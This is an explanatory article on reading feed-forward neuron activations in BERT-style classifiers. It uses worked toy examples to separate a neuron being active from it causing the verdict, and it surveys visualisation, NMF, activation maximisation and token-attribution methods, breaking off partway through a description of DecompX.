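# Reading feed-forward neuron activations to explain a small text classifier's verdict

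## What a feed-forward neuron does in a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage to one of a few fixed categories, such as positive or negative for a review, or human-written or machine-written for an essay. Many small classifiers start from BERT, a neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2018, or from DistilBERT, a compressed version from the company Hugging Face. These networks have already been trained on unlabelled text, and developers fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of their own task. The resulting classifiers are usually accurate. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, report 92.8 percent accuracy on IMDb film reviews for DistilBERT and 93.5 percent for BERT. However, neither network's output explains why it classified a particular review as negative.

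We can look for the reason behind a text classifier's verdict in its neurons. Each neuron turns its input into a single number, its activation, and software can record these numbers and colour the words of a passage by them. Whether a neuron's activation explains the verdict depends on where the neuron sits in the computation and what its output can affect. A strong activation on "terrible", for example, does not by itself show that the neuron made the verdict negative.

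The neurons are in the network's feed-forward layers, which researchers began studying later than the attention layers. In *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, Vijayakumar (2023) searched for neuron-level studies of feed-forward layers published between 2018 and 2022 and selected seven papers.

### From a sentence to a verdict

BERT is a transformer, a network that keeps one vector for each piece of the text and updates all the vectors layer by layer. It first cuts the passage into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special classification token, CLS, always goes in front (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the paper's two main models. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position and the text segment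 it belongs to.

Twelve layers follow, each with a self-attention block and a feed-forward block. Self-attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions to the vector at each position, and in BERT that information can come from text on either side. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. A feed-forward neuron therefore receives only one position's vector at a time, so it can respond to "not good" only if attention has already brought information about both words into that vector.

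Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Their analysis concerns decoder models, which predict the next word, and leaves out layer normalisation for simplicity. BERT makes that omission costly. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives the order of steps in BERT and in the original transformer, with a normalisation after every addition:

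h = LN(x + Attention(x))

x′ = LN(h + FFN(h))

Here x is the vector entering the layer, x′ is the vector leaving it, FFN is the feed-forward block, and LN is layer normalisation. LN subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. It therefore divides whatever a neuron adds in layer 3 by an amount that depends on the rest of the vector, and later layers divide it again. As a result, the same activation can affect the verdict more in one passage than in another.

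After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the CLS position. Fine-tuning adds a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class, and multiplying the CLS vector by this matrix gives one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The verdict margin is the predicted class's pre-softmax score minus the alternative's. DistilBERT has the same design but with six layers instead of twelve. Sanh and colleagues kept the vector width but removed the segment embeddings and the pooler, a small layer that BERT places on top of the CLS vector.

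A practical consequence follows for anyone reading neurons. In the final layer, the feed-forward block at every position except CLS changes a vector that the classifier then discards. Suppose a display shows a layer-12 neuron firing hard on the word "terrible". That activation cannot have affected the verdict at all, because no attention step remains to carry it to CLS. Neurons in earlier layers can matter at any position, but only through later attention. (A classifier that averages the vectors of all positions, as some do, escapes this restriction.)

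### Reading and writing

The feed-forward block widens the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and narrows the vector again:

FFN(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

In BERT-base, W_in is a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and W_out has 768 rows and 3,072 columns. The b terms are constant offsets. The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) uses ReLU as σ. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. BERT instead uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that falls as low as about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. A BERT neuron that looks switched off may therefore still have a small negative activation.

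A feed-forward neuron is one of the 3,072 units in the wide middle. Write r_i for row i of W_in, b_i for the matching entry of b_in, and c_i for column i of W_out. The block then separates into neurons:

a_i = σ(r_i·x + b_i)

FFN(x) = b_out + a_1·c_1 + a_2·c_2 + … + a_3072·c_3072

The row r_i determines what the neuron responds to, because the dot product r_i·x is large when the incoming vector x points in the direction of r_i. The column c_i is a direction in the 768-number space, and the neuron adds it to the stream scaled by the activation a_i. Both r_i and c_i are fixed after fine-tuning, so only the amount added changes from one passage to the next.

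Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this arithmetic its best-known interpretation. They call the row a key and the column a value, by analogy with a memory that compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of the stored values. A classical memory of this kind uses softmax, so that the weights on the values sum to one. A feed-forward block has no such constraint, and many neurons can be strongly active together. (Geva and colleagues leave out the bias terms in their basic formula; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the same sum with them.)

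The evidence for this interpretation comes from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, not from a classifier. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output vocabulary matrix to get a ranking of next words, then checked whether the top-ranked word matched the one that followed the text that activated the key most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent they give for a random guess. A sentiment classifier has no next word to predict, so the nearest equivalent is to compare a neuron's column with the difference between the two class-weight rows. The poor agreement in the lower layers is a reason not to trust that comparison far from the output.

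Their counts also suggest that a single neuron can explain only part of a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer combined the outputs of these neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases, its top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron in it.

BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and DistilBERT has 6 × 3,072 = 18,432. Each neuron takes a separate value at each token position, so a 20-token passage yields 737,280 activations in BERT-base. Geva and colleagues write that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which is right if the embeddings are left out. In a model as small as BERT-base, word embeddings make up a good part of the total, so the feed-forward layers hold about half of the 110 million parameters.

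### Two meanings of "neuron"

Papers on BERT use the word "neuron" for two different objects, and which one a paper studied affects which displays its results apply to. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) counted each of the 768 entries in the CLS vector after each of 12 layers as a neuron, for a total of 9,216. These are hidden-state coordinates, the entries of the vector that passes between layers. As they point out, Borile and Abrate (2025) had instead studied the 3,072 units inside each feed-forward block of a fine-tuned BERT detector. Both usages are established, and Blicharz and Grunwald state which one they follow, but many researchers do not.

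The case for treating feed-forward neurons as natural units rests on the function σ, which acts on each number separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by contrast with the residual stream. If an engineer rotates every vector in the residual stream and builds the reverse rotation into all the weights that read from it, the network computes the same result as before, layer normalisation aside, although every coordinate now holds a different number. The architecture therefore gives the residual stream's original coordinates no special role.

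The same trick fails in the middle of the feed-forward block. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the function. The computation therefore depends on the axes of the wide layer, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

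A layer needs a privileged basis before it makes sense to ask what a single neuron stands for. A privileged basis makes a network more likely to align meaningful features with single neurons but does not guarantee it. A network may also represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition.

Recent evidence suggests that the choice of unit matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model far larger than BERT, sentences that called for a choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's preference when all other units took their average values. Sets of feed-forward activations were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates taken from the block's output, after W_out had mixed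 the neurons together. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the elementwise nonlinearity explains the gap. The task resembles classification in that it measures a difference between two scores, but it would take a separate test to show whether the factor of a hundred holds for a fine-tuned BERT.

Hidden-state coordinates are less arbitrary in practice than the rotation argument implies. In large transformers, a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a language model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. Simplifying layer normalisation so that it no longer favoured any axis did not remove them. The paper tentatively attributes them to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the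 update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language model trained with plain gradient descent showed no privileged basis in its residual stream. A coordinate can therefore carry real information, as the detection work on frozen BERT also assumes, but unlike a feed-forward neuron, it owes its special status to training rather than to the network's formula.

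### Three claims about one neuron

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

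Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test whether it is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

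Neuron displays are easy to over-trust because the numbers in them are real. The model did compute that activation. But a sentence such as "the negation neuron made this review negative" packs together three claims that need different evidence:

- The neuron was active. One run of the model on one passage settles this.
- The neuron responds to X, for instance to negation. This is a claim about many passages, including those without X, on which the neuron should stay quiet.
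- The neuron produced the verdict. This is a claim about what the margin would have been had the activation been different.

A small invented classifier shows how the claims come apart. It has two inputs: n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise. It has three neurons:

a1 = ReLU(g)

a2 = ReLU(n + g − 1)

a3 = ReLU(5n)

margin = 2·a1 − 4·a2 + 0·a3

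The margin here is the positive class's score minus the negative class's score, so its sign gives the verdict. The rows of W_in are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 0). Per unit of activation, the three neurons' columns change the margin by 2, −4 and 0, respectively. The example omits attention, normalisation and later layers, and assumes that both words have already been combined into a single vector.

| Input | a1 | a2 | a3 | Margin |
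|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

On "good" alone, a1 contributes +2 and the verdict is positive. On "not good", all three neurons are active. a1 still contributes +2, but a2 contributes −4, so the margin falls to −2. a3 is by far the most active neuron, with a value of 5, so a display sorted by activation would put it at the top even though it contributes nothing.

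The first two claims hold for a3. It was active on "not good", and it fires whenever "not" is present and never otherwise. The third claim is false, since the margin would stay at −2 whatever value a3 took. Neuron a2 changed the verdict. It responds only to the two words together and had an activation of just 1.

The size of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. With ReLU, multiplying the neuron's row and bias by 5 and dividing its column by 5 makes the displayed activation five times larger without changing the network's output. GELU, which BERT uses, lacks this exact symmetry, but the block's output still depends on the activation multiplied by the column, and a display of activations leaves out the column.

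The word "not" did change the verdict, so the explanation based on a3 is tempting because it is half right. Deleting "not" switches off both a2 and a3 and raises the margin from −2 to +2, so this test does not isolate the effect of a3. A display limited to the most active neuron would not show the change in a2, and the drop in a3 from 5 to 0 would look like confirmation.

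## Recording and displaying activations

To display a neuron's activation, software first has to copy it out of the running model. Programmers do this with a hook, a function attached to one named step of the network. Each time the network runs that step, the hook receives the step's input and output and can save either without altering the computation.

What a hook records depends on which step it is attached to and whether it saves that step's input or output. A hook on W_out, the feed-forward block's output matrix, records feed-forward neurons if it saves the input and mixtures of them if it saves the output. Ecco, an open-source library for inspecting transformers, finds the step by its name in the model's code. Alammar (2021) describes the values Ecco captures from BERT as the 3,072 neurons of each layer after GELU.

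After a forward pass, Ecco's *Language Model* class gathers the saved values into an array with four axes: batch, layer, neuron and token position. Each entry is one neuron's activation at one position in one text. Ecco numbers layers from 0, so layer 4 is the fifth layer. If a batch contains several reviews, the software usually pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which also get activations.

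The array does not contain weights, attention patterns or class scores. Ecco's standard way of loading a BERT-type model leaves out the classification head, so the run that produces the activations does not produce a verdict. Someone studying a sentiment classifier this way also has to run the complete classifier.

### Heat maps and ranked lists

A heat map displays part of the array as colours. It can shade each token by one neuron's activation, or show many neurons in a grid with a row per neuron and a column per token. Alammar's 2020 article *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* shows such grids for DistilGPT2, a six-layer language model, as it continued the sequence "1, 2, 3". The first grid covered 200 of the 3,072 neurons in layer 4 and coloured only positive activations. Alammar found a single forward pass difficult to interpret this way. Grouping neurons with similar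 activations into clusters helped. One cluster fired most when the model produced a number, another fired most when it produced a comma, and a third fired more strongly as the numbers rose.

The shading does not show which way a neuron pushes the verdict. A heat map of the previous section's invented classifier would give a1 and a2 the same colour on "not good", although they push the margin in opposite directions. The shading also depends on the scale. If the darkest colour stands for the largest value in the whole grid, one very active neuron makes all the others look pale. If each row has its own scale, a neuron that never exceeds 0.1 looks as active as one that reaches 5.

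A ranked list shows the neurons with the highest activations. It needs one number per neuron, so the analyst must choose a position, such as CLS, or take the maximum or average over all tokens. Taking the maximum can put a final-layer neuron at the top because it fired on a word whose vector the classifier discards. Ranking by raw activation also favours neurons whose activations are high on any text. Dividing each activation by the neuron's largest value on other text favours neurons that are unusually active on this passage. Neither ranking uses the neurons' output weights.

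Public sites now add machine-written labels to displays of this kind. Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 small neuron shows two such labels. The one from GPT-4 Turbo is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while the one from GPT-5 describes mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

### Grouping neurons by matrix factorisation

A grid with 18,432 rows is too large to read, so Alammar compressed it with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which researchers had already used on image models. NMF takes a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

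A ≈ W·H, with no negative entries in W or H

For m neurons, n tokens and k factors, W is m × k and H is k × n. The usual procedure minimises the sum of squared differences between A and W·H. Each factor is a group of neurons that tend to fire together. Its column in W gives each neuron's weight in the group, and its row in H gives how strongly the group fires at each token.

Suppose three neurons have these activations:

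| | "good" | "," | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Two factors reproduce the table exactly. The first has neuron weights (2, 1, 0) and token strengths (1, 0, 2), so an analyst might call it the praise group. The second has neuron weights (0, 1, 3) and token strengths (0, 1, 0), and responds only to the comma. Neuron 2 belongs to both. Doubling a factor's neuron weights and halving its token strengths leaves the product unchanged, so the height of a factor's curve is arbitrary, and comparing two curves doesn't show which group was more active.

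Because neither matrix has negative entries, factors can only add to one another. Alammar had first tried principal component analysis, a standard compression method that allows negative values, and found those values hard to interpret. But GELU produces negative activations, and Ecco's *NMF* class replaces them all with zero before it factorises. Each lost value is small, but many neurons in a layer can be slightly negative at once, and the model uses all of those values.

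The analyst also chooses the layers and the number of factors. Unless the analyst specifies a range, Ecco stacks the neurons of all recorded layers into one matrix, so a factor can combine neurons from the first and last layers. It uses ten factors by default and never more than there are token positions. The code does not test whether ten is a good number. Fitting error alone is not enough to choose the number, because the best fit with eleven factors is always at least as close as the best fit with ten. The search starts from random values with a fixed seed, so repeated runs find the same groups, but a different seed might lead to different ones.

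Ecco's display plots H as a column of small line graphs, one per factor, and shades the text when the user points at a graph. It does not show W, so the user can see where a factor was active but not which neurons make it up.

Alammar's early examples show how much the results depend on the number of factors. With two factors for DistilGPT2's counting sequence, one tracked the numbers and the other the commas. With five factors for the same model and sequence, the number factor split into three, for the start, middle and end of the sequence, and a new factor responded only to the first token. The number and comma factors also shared many neurons. Alammar counted 5,449 neurons in the number factor and 8,542 in the comma factor, with 4,365 in both, so about four-fifths of the number factor's neurons were also in the comma factor.

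The 2021 paper reprints a display from the earlier article, whose neuron examples use DistilGPT2. The display shows ten factors from layer 0 for a passage of Dostoyevsky. One factor was active on pronouns, and others were active at the beginning, middle and end of the passage, which Alammar attributes to neurons sensitive to position. For BERT, the project's description of Ecco shows groups of neurons that fire on punctuation or on pronouns. The 2021 paper's one quantitative experiment on BERT used linear probes, not these displays, to predict each token's part of speech from all the activations in a layer. The probes' accuracy ranged from 84.7 to 94.6 percent. None of this work involved a classifier's verdict. Alammar advises researchers to treat visualisations as a starting point for testable, falsifiable hypotheses.

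*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied NMF to classifiers made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, on film and beer reviews. It factorised a layer of the classification head, so its units are not feed-forward neurons. To avoid negative values, it added a ReLU to the head, which changes the model instead of the data. Each column of A, in the notation above, stood for a sentence or a whole review instead of a token.

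Jourdan and colleagues then measured how much each factor affected the output, which Ecco's display does not do. They varied the strength of each factor, passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the head, and ranked the factors by how much the output varied. On IMDb reviews, deleting factors in this order reduced the output faster than deleting them in random order, so the factors had some connection to the verdict. However, they named the factors by hand and concede that another person might choose different names.

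Activations rebuilt by NMF can closely match the originals and still produce a different verdict. NMF counts an error of 0.1 equally in every neuron, but the class scores may depend strongly on one neuron and hardly at all on another. *FACE* (2025) therefore adds a penalty to the objective when the rebuilt activations change the classification head's predictions.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, removed two limitations of Ecco's version. They required only the token strengths to be non-negative, so they could keep negative activations and allow a neuron to have a negative weight in a group. They also multiplied each group's weights by the block's output matrix to get the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, they used 100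 to 400 groups and tested them by amplifying a group while the model generated text. A comparable test on a fine-tuned BERT would amplify a group and measure the change in the verdict margin.

### Synthesising an input for one neuron

All the displays so far start from supplied text. Activation maximisation instead starts from a neuron and constructs an input that activates it as strongly as possible. The method comes from image research, where it produces pictures of the stripes or textures that most activate a neuron. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a pretrained BERT-base without task-specific fine-tuning in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*.

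Baeumel and colleagues placed one artificial token between CLS and the closing separator. A real token corresponds to a list of 30,522 numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the artificial token, they let these numbers take any value, started with random ones, and changed them over 5,000 steps in the direction that raised the target's activation, while keeping BERT's weights fixed. Their targets were 924 of the 9,216 numbers that come out of W_out across the twelve layers, rather than feed-forward neurons.

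The synthesised inputs did not resemble any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word vector was 0.124, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The three nearest words for one unit in layer 1 were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". In 99.7 percent of cases, the nearest word was not the word that activated the unit most. The synthesised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word.

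Baeumel and colleagues infer that single units do not encode words and that explaining a unit by the word that activates it most misses about 97 percent of its potential. The second inference is doubtful as a claim about how BERT processes text. No passage can produce the synthesised vectors, so an activation of 42.5 may lie far outside the range the unit reaches in use. Baeumel and colleagues say they may have found adversarial inputs, meaning artificial patterns that exploit the network without revealing what it normally detects. Testing single tokens without context also cannot reveal a unit that responds to a phrase such as "not good".

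Larger groups gave more recognisable results. For each of 100 words, they selected the units that the word activated most and synthesised an input for the whole group. With 10 units, the original word was almost never the nearest to the synthesised input. With 250 units, it was nearest in 36 percent of cases when they ranked units by raw activation, and in 67 percent when they first divided each activation by the unit's maximum over the vocabulary. They acknowledge that the selection is partly circular, because the word determined the group. But the gap between 36 and 67 percent shows that the scale used to rank units can matter a great deal.

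### Attaching concepts to a 64-neuron layer

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained an LSTM classifier, much smaller than BERT, to sort AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. The classifier reached 90 percent accuracy, and they recorded the activations of its last dense layer, which has 64 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has one activation per article, so a token heat map would require further analysis.

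They assigned concepts to each neuron in four steps:

1. Find the neuron's highest activation on the test articles.
2. Put articles that reach at least 80 percent of that value in a positive set, and articles at or below 20 percent in a negative set.
3. Extract the most distinctive terms of the positive set with TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in some texts but rare overall, and discard terms that are also common in the negative set.
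4. Look up the remaining terms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and use their most common noun senses as the neuron's concepts.

Eleven neurons never fired or yielded no usable noun. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences containing the concepts and 20 without them. Das and colleagues first checked the neurons on half of these sentences, and 31 passed the 80 percent threshold on at least 80 percent of their target sentences. Of those 31, 25 did so again on the other half.

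The Mann-Whitney test then compared each neuron's activations on target and non-target sentences. It ranks all of a neuron's activations together and tests whether one group tends to rank higher. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level for 23 of the 25 neurons.

The published z-scores and rates are inconsistent for some neurons if Das and colleagues used the same sentences and the same threshold throughout, as they describe. Twenty neurons have a z-score of −3.7796, which, with ten sentences in each group, means that every target sentence activates the neuron more than every non-target sentence. But for 15 of these neurons, the rates put at least one target sentence below the threshold and at least one non-target sentence above it.

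The labels may also be narrower than what the neurons detect. Seven of the 25 neurons share the concepts Iraq, Baghdad and Gaza Strip, which were prominent in the World articles of the time. A neuron that responds to international news in general could pass the test just as well, unless the non-target sentences included World news from other places.

Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate neurons, "which in turn influence the network's output". They tested only whether concepts activate neurons. They did not change any neuron's activation or report the weights from the 64 neurons to the four classes. A neuron labelled "software, code, internet" might raise the Sci/Tech score, lower the Sports score or have almost no effect, and its activations on the test sentences would be the same in each case.

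## Tracing an activation back to the input tokens

A heat map shows where a neuron was active, but not which words activated it. In convolutional classifiers, an older design than BERT, the two are almost the same, and the words that produced a value can be looked up directly.

### The convolutional case

A convolutional text classifier slides a set of filters over a passage. Each filter scores every group of neighbouring words of a fixed length, called an n-gram. Max-pooling then keeps the highest score that each filter gave anywhere in the passage, and a final layer computes the class scores from these pooled values. For a filter that covers three words, the score is

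score = w_1·f_1 + w_2·f_2 + w_3·f_3

where w_1 to w_3 are the word vectors and f_1 to f_3 are the filter's weights for the three slots.

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) traces each pooled value to the n-gram that produced it and then to single words. In the paper's classifier for electronics reviews, one filter gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, of which "still" contributed 1.58, "working" 1.22 and "perfect" 3.62. The breakdown is exact because a word has the same vector in every passage and the filter only multiplies and adds.

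Tracing one score to its source doesn't show everything the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues grouped the high-scoring n-grams of a filter trained on Yelp reviews by their slot scores and found two unrelated patterns. The larger group, with 83 percent of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing", in which the third word contributed most to the score. The other group contained phrases that begin with "go wrong", in which the first two words contributed most. Both patterns indicate praise, since reviewers mostly use "go wrong" to say that you can't go wrong with something.

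A single word can also lower a filter's score for a phrase. In the electronics classifier, one filter's score was 9.42 for "is surprisingly good" but only 1.7 for "is not good". "Is" and "good" each contributed the same amount to both scores, but "surprisingly" added 4.32 and "not" subtracted 3.4. Max-pooling usually discards such a low score, so a display of winning n-grams would omit "is not good" and the effect of "not" on the filter.

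Max-pooling selects a phrase even when nothing in the passage fits the filter. In a favourable product review, it selected "looking and offers" for a filter that supports the negative class. Jacovi and colleagues removed such accidental matches by setting a threshold for each filter. They chose the lowest threshold at which at least 75 percent of the values above it came from passages that the classifier assigned to the filter's class. On film reviews, this discarded about 44 percent of the pooled values and slightly improved accuracy.

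Even with an exact trace, you can't predict how much deleting the highest-scoring phrase would lower the pooled value, because the next-highest score would replace it. If that score were 6.3, deleting "still working perfect" would lower the pooled value by only 0.12.

### Why attention breaks the trace

A feed-forward neuron in BERT first computes a weighted sum of its input vector, but attention has already mixed information from other positions into that vector. A neuron that fires at the word "good" may therefore be responding to a "not" several words earlier.

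*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows that a learned linear mapping and a nearest-neighbour search can recover which token a later vector started from. It also introduces Hidden Token Attribution, a gradient-based measure of how much every other token contributed to that vector. A vector can remain recognisable as the one for "good" and still carry a lot of information about neighbouring tokens.

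The hidden state at one token can carry information from other tokens, and the special tokens that BERT adds to every passage are an extreme case. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) studied a BERT-base model fine-tuned for sentiment. They could remove CLS and the closing separator from the input without changing the output, yet the hidden states at those two positions were the most important. They suggest that BERT uses the separator to collect information from the sentence. If so, a heat map that colours the separator is showing a response to other words in the sentence.

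Attribution methods try to recover those words. Each takes a function f that turns the input vectors into one number, and gives every token a share of that number. For a neuron, f is its activation at one position, and for a verdict, f is a class score or the verdict margin.

The neuron a2 from the invented classifier in the first section is a convenient test case. It computes a2 = ReLU(n + g − 1), where n marks "not" and g marks "good", so its activation on "not good" is 1. Several methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, which here is n = 0 and g = 0.

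| Method | "not" | "good" | Total | Computation for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | n + 1 forward passes |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 2 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | often 100 to 1,000 forward and backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | about one forward and one backward pass |
| DecompX | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | one forward pass with n vectors at every position |
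| DiffMask | keep | keep | none | training a second network, then a forward pass per passage |

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one token at a time and measures the change:

score_i = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced)

The neuron activates only when both "not" and "good" are present, so removing either word lowers a2 from 1 to 0. Each word therefore gets credit for the full activation.

Occlusion gives redundant words too little credit. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) uses the example "The movie was great and amusing". Removing either adjective may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both can score close to zero. The same can happen in a single neuron. Suppose that a4 = ReLU(1 − u − v), where u is 1 if "great" is present and 0 otherwise, and v does the same for "amusing". Either word alone makes a4 zero. If a sentence contains both, occlusion scores each word 0, although removing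 both would raise the activation to 1.

Testing groups of tokens would catch this, but a 20-token passage has more than a million possible groups.

The choice of replacement token also affects the results. Modarressi and colleagues use BERT's mask token because it appeared constantly in BERT's pre-training. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared replacements using LIME, which masks random subsets of tokens many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The token for unknown words gave better results than the mask token in most of their settings. They suspect that the mask token did worse because their fine-tuning never used it. Deleting tokens did worse on average than either replacement.

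Occlusion is slow for explaining one class score but efficient for explaining many neurons, because each forward pass computes every neuron's activation. For a 20-token passage, 21 passes (one on the full passage and one with each token occluded) give the effect of each token on all 36,864 feed-forward neurons of BERT-base, at every position. Computing gradients the usual way takes a separate backward pass for each neuron and position.

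### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

The gradient of f with respect to a token's vector shows how fast f would change if that vector moved slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the two:

score_i = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

On "not good", a2 is active, and its slope with respect to both n and g is 1. Both inputs are also 1, so each input's score is 1. The scores add up to 2, although the activation is 1, because they leave out the neuron's bias of −1.

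The method also fails on a4, for much the same reason occlusion does. With both adjectives present, a4 is off and its slope is zero, so both words score 0. Some researchers skip the multiplication and use only the length of the gradient vector. Length is never negative, so it shows how sensitive f is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers f.

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

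score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (average of ∇_i f between b and x)

For a2, n and g both equal t along the line as t goes from 0 to 1, so the neuron's value is ReLU(2t − 1). The slope with respect to each word's input is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and each word gets 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), apart from numerical error. For a4, each adjective gets −0.5, which correctly accounts for the two words together lowering the activation from 1 to 0.

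The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is "good" alone (n = 0, g = 1), then "not" gets 1 and "good" gets 0. Both answers are correct, but one compares "not good" with an empty passage and the other compares it with "good".

In the invented classifier, zero means that a word is absent. BERT has no vector with that meaning, so analysts choose among the zero vector and the vectors for padding, masked or unknown tokens. De Cao and colleagues speculate that integrated gradients showed no clear pattern in their question-answering example mainly because the zero baseline was unsuitable. Most points on the line also do not correspond to any word, so the average includes gradients at inputs that BERT never receives in normal use.

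### Passing shares from layer to layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, applied it to a convolutional classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. If unit b has relevance R_b, each unit a that feeds into it receives

R_b · z_ab / (sum of z_ab over all units a)

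where z_ab is a's activation times the connecting weight, plus an equal share of b's bias. (A small extra term keeps the denominator away from zero.) At max-pooling, the winning position receives everything. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

For a2, the bias of −1 splits into two shares of −0.5. Each word's z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each receives 0.5 of the activation. If a2 had a third input with the value 0, the bias would split three ways, so "not" and "good" would each receive 2/3 and the absent third input would receive −1/3. The neuron's activation would be the same, so the difference comes only from the rule for sharing the bias. BERT needs further rules for attention and layer normalisation, which the newsgroup classifier did not contain.

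Arras and colleagues compared the convolutional network's heat maps with those of a linear classifier that was about equally accurate (80.1 percent, against the network's 80.2). The linear classifier gave high relevance to words such as "the" and "of", while the network concentrated on words related to the topic. They concluded that the network was better at identifying relevant words, though they called this judgement subjective. However, a linear classifier's score is a sum of one term per word and a constant, so its heat map was close to an exact account of what it computed. The network's heat map was more plausible, but a plausible heat map is not necessarily faithful to the computation.

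Researchers also use integrated gradients and RelP, a relative of relevance propagation, to score neurons instead of tokens, as a later section explains.

DecompX, by Modarressi and colleagues, works forwards through the network. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries each part through the network separately. Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors, so it can be applied to each part separately if the weights are treated as constants. Layer normalisation can also be applied to each part separately if every part is divided by the standard deviation of the complete vector.

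The function σ in the feed-forward block is harder, because σ of a sum is generally not the sum of the σ's. DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the current input:

θ = σ(s) / s

share of token k = θ · s_k
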